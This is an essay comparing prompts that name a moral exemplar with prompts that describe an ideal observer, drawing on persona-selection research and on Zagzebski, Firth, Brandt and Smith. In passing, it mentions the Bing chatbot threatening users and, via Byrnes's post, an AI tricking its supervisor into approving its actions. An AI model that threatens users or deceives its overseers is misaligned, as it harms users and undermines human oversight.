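# Naming a moral exemplar or describing an ideal observer in prompts to language models

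## The two kinds of prompt

People who want a moral judgement from a language model can tell it whose judgement to give. Some name a *moral exemplar*, a real or fictional individual whose conduct or judgement the model is to follow, as in "What would Jesus do?" or "Answer as Confucius." Others describe an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical judge identified only by a list of properties, such as having all the facts, favouring no one and staying calm. In moral philosophy, Linda Zagzebski has built a theory of ethics around admirable individuals, and Roderick Firth gave the ideal observer its best-known definition in 1952.

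The choice between them matters when the two judges might disagree. Suppose a son learns that his father has been stealing from the company he works for, and asks a model whether to report him. The prompts below differ only in their opening line.

| Wording | Opening line of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Moral exemplar | "Answer as Confucius would." |
| Ideal observer | "Answer as a judge would who knows every relevant fact, is impartial among the people affected, and is calm." |
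| Unnamed good person | "Answer as a wise and ethical person would." |

A prompt that invokes an unnamed good person, such as "a wise and ethical person", falls between the two kinds. It names nobody and lists no properties that one could check without already holding a moral view. Whether a judge knows the facts of a theft is a factual matter, but someone who would report the father and someone who would not disagree about whether a judge is ethical. The wording therefore leaves the choice of standard to whatever the model's training has attached to "wise" and "ethical".

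### How a prompt changes which character answers

A developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text. Given a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network until those probabilities fit the text well. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write each one as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), the chance of the next token given all the tokens before it. To produce a reply, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Researchers call a network with only this training a *base model*.

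The next words of a text depend heavily on who is writing it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of speeches by Barack Obama. A network that continues them well must contain some model of Obama. To continue a web forum thread, it must likewise reproduce the aims and temperament of the people posting. A *persona* is a character of this kind whose voice the model uses to answer.

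This is why an opening line can affect a base model so much, since it is evidence about whose words will follow. Shanahan and his co-authors described how developers usually turned a base model into a chatbot at the time. The developer put a hidden preamble before the conversation, describing the part the chatbot plays, and added some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever someone who fits the preamble would say. On this account the chatbot is role-playing, and the parts available to it come from the novels, biographies, interviews and news reports in the training text. Shanahan and his colleagues explained some alarming behaviour the same way. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love for users or threatened them in February 2023, they thought it was following the familiar plots of the rejected lover and the rogue machine, not acting on a hidden agenda.

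Shanahan and colleagues consider the comparison with an actor misleading in one respect, because a language model has not settled on a part before it begins. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with all its earlier answers. Each answer had narrowed the set of candidates, but the model had not chosen an object at the start. They propose that characters work the same way, and that at any point in a conversation the model holds a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far.

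One can put the idea in a line:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(answer | character, prompt)

where the sum runs over the possible characters. The formula describes behaviour; Shanahan and his co-authors take no position on whether a network represents separate characters internally. Still, it separates two ways in which a moral prompt can fail. The wording may put most of the weight on the wrong character, so that "Confucius" yields a dispenser of mock proverbs. Or it may spread the weight over several characters who would advise the son differently, in which case the advice he gets depends on the draw.

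Most people today do not use base models. Developers follow the first stage of training, called pre-training, with post-training, in which they take conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the network to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. Much of post-training is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The *Assistant* is the resulting persona, which a chat model adopts unless asked for another.

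Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment research blog, argue that the role-play account largely survives this second stage, and they call their version *the persona selection model*. In its formal statement, pre-training gives the network a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example then serves as evidence. If the example pairs an input x with a reply y, hypotheses on which the Assistant would say y gain weight, and the others lose weight. Post-training narrows the distribution without reducing it to a single character, so the words of a later prompt can still shift it.

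Two experiments bear on names and descriptions. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states, although the fine-tuning had not taught it that number. The old bird names were evidence of a speaker from that period, and the model took on other traits of such a speaker. In the other, researchers fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any German replies from Pangolin. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. A name in a prompt can thus elicit conduct that the model has only read about, such as that of Confucius.

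Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the theory explains, and they think its strict form, on which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses, is probably too strong. One of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's sentence, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the test, the base model typically stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences seem to affect what the model writes even when it writes as someone else. If so, a chat model that answers "as Confucius" may produce Confucius as the Assistant would play him, with some of the Assistant's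 own caution and manners.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises another difficulty. In its experiments, models were fine-tuned on short stories about human beings only, yet the Assistant picked up habits from the characters, more often from helpful ones than from dismissive ones. The paper says that this may conflict with the persona selection model as an account of the Assistant. But that conflict concerns how training text affects the Assistant. It does not undermine the more modest claim that matters for prompts, that context shifts which character the model writes as. When a prompt called up an unhelpful persona, that persona picked up more from the unhelpful characters.

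The theory also suggests that the middle wording, which tells a chat model to answer as a wise and ethical person, may change little because it is close to the persona the model already has. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as teaching a model to converse as "a helpful, knowledgeable, and ethical person would". Naming Confucius or listing the properties of an ideal observer calls for a larger move away from that default.

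### Answering, grading and training

The prompts discussed so far instruct a model how to answer. Developers can also use the same wording to instruct a model how to grade answers from elsewhere, or as the criterion for training a model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses persona descriptions in all three ways. Its characters are ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five unnamed types of people that a historical period might produce.

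Sturgeon and colleagues had the model answer under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation, which gave the character's identity, era, style of speech and limits of knowledge. A second model scored each answer from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). For training, they wrote a short "constitution" for each character that set out its voice and worldview. A teacher model wrote replies that followed the constitution, and the training pushed the student model towards those replies and away from its own out-of-character ones. They then fine-tuned the student further on descriptions of itself that it had written in character. This is a form of *character training*, fine-tuning meant to give a model lasting traits, usually from a written description. Sturgeon and colleagues applied it to historical personas, though developers mostly apply it to the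 Assistant.

With a moral wording, the grading prompt might read "Which of these two replies to the son would Confucius approve of?" or "Which would a fully informed, impartial and calm judge approve of?" The grader has to apply a standard to someone else's text, but it does not have to speak in anyone's voice. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. For example, it might imitate the style of the *Analects*, the collection of sayings traditionally attributed to Confucius, and still misjudge which reply he would prefer.

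Grading is often combined with training. Shanahan and colleagues mention training in which another model acts as a critic and provides the feedback. If that critic applies a moral wording, the trained model learns from its verdicts, and a mistaken reading of the wording affects a great many examples at once. This is harder for a developer to fix than it is for a user to rephrase a prompt after disliking an answer "as Confucius". The people who later talk to the trained model may also never see the wording that shaped it.

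### The father who steals

The son's question is a useful test because the *Analects* contains a close parallel. In passage 13.18, as translated in *The Analects of Confucius* (Eno, 2015), the Lord of She tells Confucius about an upright man in his district who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that upright men where he comes from behave differently: "Fathers cover up for their sons and sons cover up for their fathers." He holds that uprightness is found in this conduct.

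On its face the passage tells the son not to report his father, but it was contested early on and still is. Eno notes that other texts praise the son who testified, and modern Chinese scholars have argued over the passage at length. According to Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, critics of Confucius take uprightness to mean impartiality, so that an upright man treats a thieving father like any other thief. They blame the passage for putting family above honesty. Defenders take uprightness here to mean the son's genuine love for his father.

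Huang rejects this division. He argues that the Chinese word for uprightness, *zhi*, includes making crooked people straight. In his view, the son should keep the theft from the authorities because a father who hasn't been exposed will listen better when his son remonstrates with him, as the son is obliged to do. A model that follows the plain reading might tell the son in the modern case only to keep quiet, while a model that follows Huang would also tell him to confront his father.

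There is also some doubt about whether Confucius said it. Weingarten (2014), in *Delinquent Fathers and Philology Lun Yu 13.18 and Related Texts*, compares the passage with parallels in other early works and concludes that it most likely derives from an anecdote in the *Lüshi chunqiu*, a compendium of the third century BCE, or from a closely related version. He warns against reading too much into such a short remark. It is safer to say that the *Analects* attributes the remark to Confucius. The doubt may matter less for a language model than for a historian, since the model learns from what people have written about Confucius, whether or not the attribution is correct.

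The ideal observer must not favour anyone as his own kin, so he cannot reason that the thief is *his* father. This removes one motive for silence but leaves the verdict open. He could approve of the son's silence if he thought that everyone is better off where sons do not inform on their fathers. He could equally give more weight to the employer's loss, or to a colleague who may take the blame. The observer would therefore not necessarily report the theft where Confucius would conceal it.

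### What to compare

One way to compare the two kinds of prompt is by what each brings in from the training text besides the standard the prompt's author wanted. The name "Confucius" may bring in an archaic tone and the opinions of an ancient society along with a view about fathers and sons. A description of an ideal observer may also bring in other associations, since the training text contains many people who claim to be impartial.

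The two kinds of prompt also differ in how narrowly their wording fixes the standard. *Precision* is how little the answers vary among readings that all satisfy the prompt, and *accuracy* is how close the answers come to the standard that the prompt's author intended. If a model always told the son to stay silent, but the author wanted him to confront his father as well, the prompt would be precise but inaccurate.

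The last question is whether the standard carries over to cases unlike those it came from, and into training. Even the close parallel is inexact. Confucius was speaking of a son who had already testified about the theft of one sheep. The modern son has not yet acted, the thefts may be continuing, and he would perhaps be informing a company's personnel department.

No known published experiment compares prompts that name a moral exemplar with prompts that fully describe an ideal observer. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments on other personas and from philosophical arguments about exemplars and observers.

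## How a name picks out a moral standard

The best-known question that invokes a moral exemplar, "What would Jesus do?", became popular through *In His Steps*, a novel that Charles Sheldon, a Congregational pastor in Topeka, Kansas, wrote in 1896. The English preacher Charles Spurgeon had used the question decades earlier, and the ideal of imitating Christ was older still. Sheldon told the story to his congregation on Sunday evenings and ended each instalment on a cliffhanger, according to Emily Bailey's 2026 history of the phrase for Fashioning Faith. An error in the copyright registration let publishers print the book without paying him, and it became one of the best-selling novels of all time. About a century later, a youth group in Holland, Michigan, ordered 300 woven bracelets with the initials WWJD. During the craze that followed, Christianity Today reported that one chain of Christian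 shops was selling 57,000 bracelets a week.

In the novel, a minister asks his congregation to pledge that for a year they will do nothing without first asking what Jesus would do. One of them, Rachel Winslow, asks who is to decide what Jesus would do in her case, since his teachings do not mention many of the problems of her time. The minister replies that they must study Jesus with the help of the Holy Spirit. When a college president asks whether they will all reach the same conclusions, the minister admits that he cannot expect that.

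Winslow wanted to know how a name can set a standard for people who never met the person named. Zagzebski bases her detailed answer on a theory about words like "water".

### How a word can refer without a description

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that speakers can fix what a natural-kind word such as "water" or "gold" refers to by pointing at a sample. "Water" then refers to whatever is the same liquid as *that*. People could use the word this way for thousands of years without knowing that water is H₂O, and even while they held false beliefs about it, because the nature of the liquid settled what the word applied to. Chemists discovered that nature later. *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski, 2010) accepts that "hammer" works differently, referring to whatever fits a description that speakers attach to the word.

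Putnam (1973) illustrated the point with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth. Its lakes and oceans hold a liquid that its inhabitants call "water". Nobody could tell it from water under normal conditions, but it has a different chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would suppose that "water" means the same there until they analysed the liquid. Putnam also thought that speakers share the work of referring. As the New Statesman (2025) explains, someone who cannot tell mushrooms apart can still use the word "chanterelles" to refer to the right fungi.

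Kripke gave a similar account of proper names. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), he held that people link a name to its bearer when they first introduce it, and later uses refer to the same bearer because a chain of earlier uses connects them to that introduction. European missionaries Latinized a Chinese name as "Confucius". On Kripke's view, a student who types "Confucius" today refers to the Chinese teacher, even if everything she believes about him is wrong.

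A name can end up with a new bearer as it passes along the chain, even if nobody means to change it. The teaching notes *Kripke's theory of reference* list two worries that the philosopher Gareth Evans raised about this. One is about babies mixed up shortly after birth. The other is about the name "Madagascar", which referred to part of the African mainland until travellers misunderstood it and applied it to the island.

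### Zagzebski's exemplarist theory

Zagzebski applies the theory of natural kinds to moral words. She starts with admiration, the emotion by which people pick out exemplars, the individuals they find most admirable. She then takes "good person" to refer through these individuals, so good persons are "persons like that", just as gold is stuff like that. Speakers can refer to good people without knowing what makes Confucius or Saint Francis good, and some may be quite mistaken about it.

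Once the exemplars are in place, Zagzebski defines the other moral terms by reference to them. In her 2010 version:

- A virtue is a trait that we admire in an admirable person.
- A right act, in given circumstances, is the one that the admirable person would take the balance of reasons to favour.
- A duty is an act that the admirable person would feel compelled to do, and would feel guilty for leaving undone.
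- A good state of affairs is one at which admirable people aim.
- A good life is one that admirable people desire.

"What would Jesus do?" resembles the second definition with Jesus as the single exemplar. The slogan is slightly different because it concerns what the exemplar would do rather than what he would judge best. Zagzebski recognises that these can differ, for example when an ordinary person is in a mess that no exemplar would have got into.

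The last step is to find out what exemplars are like. Psychologists can study living ones, and stories describe others in detail. In a later article, *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) allows that exemplars may not share a single nature. Jesus, Confucius and the Greek heroes may have nothing interesting in common, in which case "good person" would be more like "tasty drink" than like "water". She finds it more plausible that there are several ways of being good.

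A prompt's author can write "Answer as Confucius would" without first deciding which of Confucius's traits matter. This is an advantage over describing an ideal observer, which requires the author to choose the relevant traits first.

Leaving the decision open also has a drawback. The main example in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (Birondo, 2017), a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who risked his life to hide Jews from the Nazis for months. Zagzebski counts him as an exemplar of courage. But he began helping only because they paid him, and he seems to have hoped that it would make up for his past sins. On her view, we should imitate an admirable person in the respects in which he is admirable. A prompt that consists only of "Answer as Leopold Socha would" doesn't specify those respects.

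Philosophers have doubted whether admiration can support the theory. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, asks how admiration could ground morality if we already need moral concepts to recognise an exemplar. He adds that people admire others for many reasons, some of them morally bad. Zagzebski defends admiration by arguing that we have no better guarantee that our eyesight or memory is reliable. She trusts admiration when it survives reflection and other people's criticism, and she accepts that we may later decide we were wrong about someone. The circularity Stueber describes seems to me less of a problem for prompts than for moral theory.

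A prompt writer already has moral views and uses the name to convey a standard, so the name does not have to supply the foundations of ethics.

Birondo raises a different worry, about cultures that admire different people. He thinks Zagzebski's theory should not imply that "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll" settles who is admirable. In a 2010 article, she conceded that a whole community could be so wrong about its exemplars that its concept of the good was mistaken. In 2013 she wrote instead that we could not be mistaken about most exemplars, and she used the Twin Earth thought experiment to explain disagreement between groups. On this account, a group that points to brutal and greedy people when it says "good person" means something different by "good". The worry is most pressing for prompts that name nobody, because a model that has learned "a good person" from the writings of many communities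 may well give the answer that such a poll would give.

### What a model cannot observe

A language model has never met Confucius, but that alone does not make the analogy with water fail. Zagzebski points out that people can refer to uranium without having encountered it, and that Putnam could refer to elms although he was bad at recognising them. It is unclear whether a model itself refers to anything, but the user who types the name certainly does, through the chain that leads back to Confucius.

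The analogy fails at the next step, finding out what the sample is like. Scholars wrote for centuries that water was an element, until chemists in the 1780s corrected them by experimenting on water itself. A model has only text about Confucius, and a search tool would only give it more text, so it cannot correct a false attribution by observing him.

The name therefore affects the model's answer through the descriptions people have attached to it. This is close to the account of names that Kripke rejected. He may be right that "Confucius" refers to the man regardless of what anyone believes about him, but the model's advice to the son will depend on those beliefs.

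Human readers of the *Analects* can't observe Confucius either. For people long dead, Zagzebski has to rely on narratives instead of observation, and these are only as reliable as their narrators were careful. Historians can test one narrative against another, as Weingarten did with the story of the sheep, and archaeologists sometimes find new manuscripts. A model can repeat such findings and may be able to do some of the comparing. But a prompt consisting only of "Answer as Confucius would" includes no instruction to give a careful biography more weight than a calendar of misattributed quotations.

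### The person, the texts and the image

One name can mean the historical person, the figure in the main texts about him, or the image that later followers hold. Suppose someone asks a model whether Jesus would serve wine at a wedding. In the Gospel of John, Jesus turns water into wine at a wedding in Cana, so the figure in the text has no objection. Sheldon's Jesus might well object, since temperance is one of the causes that the characters of *In His Steps* take up in Jesus's name. Bailey connects the book with the Social Gospel, a Protestant movement that responded to the hardships of industrial society. A model that followed this image could advise the host not to serve wine. The views of the historical man, a Jewish preacher in first-century Galilee, are the hardest to establish. A historian who does not believe in the miracle can't simply use it as evidence of what Jesus thought about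 wine.

The meanings can differ even for someone who left a great deal of writing. Gandhi's autobiography describes how he tried to recruit Indians for the British army in 1918, but many admirers picture him as a man who would never have supported a war. He also wrote many letters and articles that the autobiography leaves out, and some of the early ones from South Africa contain disparaging remarks about black Africans. Advice to a young man about enlisting, or about how to treat his neighbours, could therefore depend on whether "Gandhi" means the man his admirers picture, the man in the autobiography or the historical person.

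We cannot tell from Kripke's theory which meaning a prompt has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that "Alice" is strictly many names, one for each occasion on which somebody gave the name. That distinguishes Jesus of Nazareth from other men called Jesus. But John and Sheldon both wrote about Jesus of Nazareth, and they differ over what he was like. An author who wants the figure in the text can write "as Jesus acts in the Gospel of Luke", which adds a description to the name. Experiments on named personas are needed to find out which meaning a model follows without such a description.

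According to Bailey, some Christians wanted a similar change to the bracelets. They objected that believers cannot always know what a divine being would do, and suggested asking "What did Jesus do?" or "What did Jesus say?" Those questions direct the reader to the Gospels, but they help only with matters the Gospels cover. In 2011 Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, warned that the original question could reduce Jesus to a moral teacher and make people forget that Christians regard him as their saviour. A prompt that uses his name only to get a moral judgement does reduce him to a moral teacher.

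Naming Confucius is complicated because he too had an exemplar. Zagzebski discusses Amy Olberding's reading of the *Analects*, in which Confucius looks up to the Duke of Zhou, an earlier statesman, while his students look up to Confucius. The book also contains layers written at different times, including the students' own teachings. A model that answers "as Confucius" could be drawing on any of these.

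### Fictional exemplars

People ask the same question about fictional characters. Brown Alumni Magazine's *What would Charles Monroe Sheldon do?* (2018) mentions mugs on which the face of Gibbs, from the television series *NCIS*, replaces the J in WWJD. Zagzebski says that we learn whom to admire from stories about both fictional and real people, but her 2010 article sets aside the differences between fiction and biography. One difference is that a fictional exemplar has no real person behind the text to study.

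There can still be facts about what is true in a story. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, analyzes statements of the form "In the fiction *f*, *A*." He considers possible worlds, complete ways that things might have been, in which someone tells the story as known fact. *A* is true in the fiction if it is true in whichever of these worlds differ least from our own. In a second version, he compares them instead with the world as the community in which the fiction originated believed it to be.

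The Bishop of Digne in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* (1862) is a good test case. He gives a former convict, Jean Valjean, a bed for the night, and Valjean steals his silver. When the police bring Valjean back, the bishop tells them the silver was a gift and gives Valjean two candlesticks as well. The novel shows that the bishop forgave a theft from himself and misled the police to protect the thief, but not what he would tell a son whose father was stealing from an employer, where someone else would bear the loss.

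Lewis's two versions could fill this gap differently. The bishop's advice might depend on whether thieves who escape punishment usually steal again. The first version uses the actual facts about thieves, and the second uses what people in Hugo's community believed about them. It is also possible that neither version settles what the bishop would advise, because the worlds that fit the novel equally well may include some in which he would tell the son to speak up and others in which he would not.

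A novelist also decides how a character's choices turn out. Valjean becomes a good man, so the bishop's mercy looks wise. If Hugo had made him rob and kill the next person who took him in, the same act would look reckless. The novel may help readers see what is admirable in mercy, but it isn't evidence that mercy reforms thieves. Nobody arranges the events of a real person's life like this, although biographers do choose which events to tell.

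In Sheldon's novel, a newspaper editor decides that Jesus would not print a long report of a prize fight, and his managing editor predicts that such a policy will ruin the paper. As the novelist, Sheldon could decide whether the prediction came true, but in 1900 he tried the same principle on a real newspaper, the *Topeka Daily Capital*, which he ran for a week. Its circulation rose from just under 12,000 to 387,000, though a week of novelty proves little about whether such a paper could last.

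### The grounding objection

Another weakness of dead and fictional exemplars is that they cannot object to what others imagine them approving. This point came up in the comments on *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The exchange is about what motivates people and might motivate AI systems, rather than about prompts.

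Byrnes asks how an AI system could do what its human supervisor would approve of without tricking the supervisor into approving. He thinks human pride offers a model. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's praise but will not deceive him to get it, because the Hugh he imagines while planning the deception is appalled by it. In a comment, Byrnes added that the admired figure could also be Jesus or a cartoon character. A physicist working on string theory, which Jesus was never in a position to evaluate, could still take pride in conduct he imagines Jesus approving of.

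A commenter called this "fictional approval" and could not think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of historical or fictional characters. The commenter thought that people in those fields mostly want approval from other living people. The commenter also worried that no feedback would correct the imagined approval if it departed from what is actually good.

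Byrnes replied that he was not proposing a plan for safe AI and was not much interested in what people mainly do. His reasoning was that if a few people sometimes act from this motive, then a brain can produce it, and he can try to work out how. He described people who take pride in a virtue they see in themselves. They sometimes act on that self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even that the people they care about most will despise them for it. He believes the motive grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval but differs from planning to win approval.

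The reply addresses the first doubt but not the second. Pride in being honest may keep someone honest when nobody is watching, but pride in a mistaken idea of virtue would be just as steady. A footnote in Byrnes's post makes a similar point. Alex's conduct depends on what he believes Hugh values, which may differ from what Hugh actually values.

When a prompt names an exemplar such as Jesus, the objection covers two separate errors. The model's version of Jesus may differ from the one the prompt writer had in mind, and the writer's version may give bad advice about the case. Readers can often catch the first error by going back to the texts. To catch the second, they need their own moral judgement, which Zagzebski also relies on when she asks whether admiration survives reflection. Only a living exemplar could read what a model wrote in her name and say that she disagrees. Other readers can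 still supply some of the missing feedback, but the name is then no longer the final authority.

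## How a list of properties picks out a moral standard

Everything true of an ideal observer follows from its description. Confucius, by contrast, was a real person, so there is a fact about how he treated his servants, even if nobody can now discover it. A prompt writer who describes an ideal observer need not worry about misattributed sayings, but any question her description doesn't settle stays open.

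Firth's 1952 definition appeared in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer", where he set out to explain what moral statements mean. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth held that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The American philosopher Richard Brandt, who developed his own version, took the reaction to be a feeling such as approval. Since the formula concerns how an observer *would* react, it can be true even if no such observer exists.

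### Firth's six properties

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list the properties that make Firth's observer ideal. He is omniscient about non-ethical facts, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and normal in all other respects.

Omniscience removes errors that come from ignorance. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives the examples of a thirsty person who no longer wants the glass in front of her once she learns that it holds poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged until she learns that he is the defence attorney. Firth limits the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts because, if the observer already knew which acts were wrong, explaining wrongness by his reactions would be circular. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that, for the same reason, Firth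 could not require knowledge of only the *morally relevant* facts, since one needs a moral view to say which those are. An omniscient judge of the stealing father therefore knows the sums involved, the company's accounts and the weather on the day, but his omniscience does not determine which of these facts he should care about.

An omnipercipient observer can picture and use all this information at the same time. People often know a fact without taking it in. The son may know that a colleague could lose her job over the missing money but hardly think about her when he decides. Omnipercipience corrects that, but a judge who vividly imagines both the colleague's dismissal and the father's disgrace still has to compare them.

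A disinterested observer gives no person or thing priority merely for being that particular person or thing. This stops him from favouring himself or his friends. It leaves open whose interests count, and whether he should add them all up or protect whoever would be worst off.

"Dispassionate" is harder to interpret. Giubilini and Savulescu take it to mean that no emotions affect the observer, including love and compassion. This prevents fear and anger from distorting his judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu mention research in which people who feared an outcome overestimated its probability. But if approval is a feeling, as Brandt supposed, an observer without emotions could not approve of anything. The word could instead mean that he lacks only the emotions that distort judgement. Someone then has to decide which ones do, and people will disagree about whether compassion for the father is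 a distortion or a proper response to his situation.

A consistent observer reacts to the same act in the same way every time, but his reaction could still be wrong. To be consistent, he also needs some view about which cases are alike, for instance whether taking money from a company is the same sort of act as taking a neighbour's sheep.

Finally, the observer is otherwise like an average human being. Without this condition, an observer with the other five properties might feel nothing about theft or suffering, or might enjoy them. This condition has to cover all the ordinary concerns that Firth does not list, and it is the vaguest part of his definition.

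### Smith's spectator and Brandt's informed chooser

Firth conceded that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe thinks this makes the observer too remote, because we can hardly tell how such a being would react and it is unclear why his reactions should bind us. He prefers the impartial spectator of Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), whom ordinary people can construct from their dealings with one another.

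Smith begins with sympathy. We imagine ourselves in another person's situation and approve of her feelings if we find that we share them. Other people judge us the same way, and we learn to see ourselves through their eyes. In time we notice that some of these onlookers lack the facts or have something to gain. That bothers us because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it. So we imagine a bystander who is well informed and has no connection with anyone involved. Smith writes that to weigh our own interests against someone else's, we must look at both "with the eyes of a third person".

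This spectator has feelings. In the son's case, he could imagine feeling the son's dread of betraying his father and the employer's resentment, and ask how far he shares each. He knows only what a well-informed bystander would know, so his reaction is easier to guess, but he could be mistaken about the facts.

Brandt's version lies between the two. In his 1959 book *Ethical Theory*, one thing is better than another if anyone who was fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer it. This wording is already close to that of a prompt. Ben-Moshe notes that Brandt used this standard mainly to test whether moral judgements are correct, while Firth was analysing what they mean.

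In his lecture *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, Brandt (1963) then moved further from Firth by denying that moral philosophy has to start from the meaning of ordinary moral words. He proposed asking which policies a person in a normal frame of mind would adopt if they had all the available relevant knowledge vividly in mind and made no mistakes in logic. Available knowledge is much less than omniscience, and the list does not include impartiality. Brandt brings in concern for others separately, by asking which rules a rational person with a normal degree of altruism would want to see in people's consciences or in the law.

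He admits that questions about acts and questions about rules can have conflicting answers, because it may be rational for someone to act against a rule he rationally supports. The son might prefer to keep quiet about his own father and also support a rule that employees' relatives report theft. Two prompts that describe the same informed judge could therefore produce opposite advice if one is about what the son should do and the other is about which rule families should follow.

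### Disagreement between ideal observers

Suppose that two observers have all six of Firth's properties. One is more troubled by the loss of trust within a family, and the other by the unfairness to the employer. Neither is mistaken about the facts or biased toward anyone involved, so nothing in the definition seems likely to lead them to agree.

Brandt challenged Firth in 1955 over possible disagreement among ideal observers and suggested a relativist version of the theory, which he thought would keep most of its other features. Firth published a reply the same year. His formula refers to *any* ideal observer, so the son's silence is wrong only if all of them would react against it. If they disagree, the silence is neither right nor wrong in Firth's sense. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, thinks that if ideal observers agreed on only some issues, this would support a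 position between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism.

In the 1963 lecture Brandt defended his own proposal against a similar charge, that any attitude would be rational for a person with suitable basic values. He replied that an attitude can be free of contradiction and still be causally impossible for a knowledgeable human being in a normal frame of mind. His example is a preference for having something good sooner rather than later. He sets aside the risk of dying first and any unpleasantness in waiting, so the only difference left is the date, which doesn't change what the experience will be like. Brandt concludes that someone who has this clearly in mind, and remembers that she is the one who will enjoy the later experience, would not reverse a preference because of the date alone.

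The example is persuasive, but it compares goods within one person's life. The son's choice would move a loss from one person to another, and seeing the facts clearly does not remove that difference. Brandt suspected that every rational person must share many more preferences. He called this "a large and programmatic claim" and did not claim to know much of the psychology that would support it.

Disagreement creates another problem when a language model gives the verdict. Firth's formula requires all observers to agree, but a single reply presents only one observer's view. The son would not learn from that reply that another judge fitting the same description might have told him the opposite.

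### What counts as normal

What counts as an average human being depends on the society. Smith noticed that the degree of politeness Russians esteemed would seem rude at the French court, and that citizens of Amsterdam and Polish nobles had different standards of extravagance. He thought that a nation's manners generally suited its situation. Such differences are harmless enough in manners, but an observer who is normal by the standards of his society may also share its prejudices.

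Ben-Moshe considers a society of slaveholders. A spectator there could give equal weight to everyone concerned but count only the other slaveholders as "everyone". More information might not help him, since he could know exactly how much the slaves suffer and still not count it. Ben-Moshe replies that the spectator develops in two stages. People first correct for misinformation and self-interest within their society's norms. They can then imagine a spectator who represents no particular society, and for whom "other people" means everyone the act affects. Virtues may vary between societies, but only within the limits this universal spectator sets.

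The reply works well against slavery, where the fault is leaving people out. It still needs a reason for stopping at people, since animals can suffer too. It also helps less when cultures count the same people but rank their claims differently. For example, the Lord of She and Confucius both counted the father and the owner of the sheep, but disagreed about what an upright son does.

Brandt's "normal frame of mind" has similar difficulties. He suggests that some attitudes may be inevitable in people who have had normal family interactions and are free of distortions from fear and anxiety. Such a background might well make someone reluctant to inform on a father. The son wants to know, among other things, whether that background improves his judgement of the case or biases it.

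### Knowing every life from the inside

Another difficulty comes from a related debate about what is good for an individual. Several philosophers have proposed that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed, an idea that leads to the ideal advisers discussed in a later section. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) motivates such theories with the case of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Her actual desire is a poor guide to her good, and better information would correct it.

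Connie Rosati and David Sobel objected that full information is too much for one mind. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, explains that the informed person must understand her possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. Rosati doubted that anyone could do so from a single point of view, because what a person can appreciate depends on what she is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable and argued that the limitations full information would remove help shape how we value things at all.

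A woman might be content in the village where she was born and never have wondered about living elsewhere. An observer who also knows from the inside what it is like to be an airline pilot can't fully share her contentment, which depends on never having compared her life with another. If he forgets the pilot's life to share her contentment, he is no longer fully informed. Rosati and Sobel were writing about one person's possible lives, but Firth's observer has a harder task because he must imagine everyone's lives at once.

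Zagzebski raises a related worry, that it is much harder to imagine being omniscient than being impartial. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we need only predict the observer's reactions, just as people can predict how a bat will behave without sharing its echolocation. This is a good answer to how we could know the observer's verdict, but it does not meet the objection from Rosati and Sobel. The bat analogy assumes that there is something to predict, and they doubt that there could be a coherent ideal observer.

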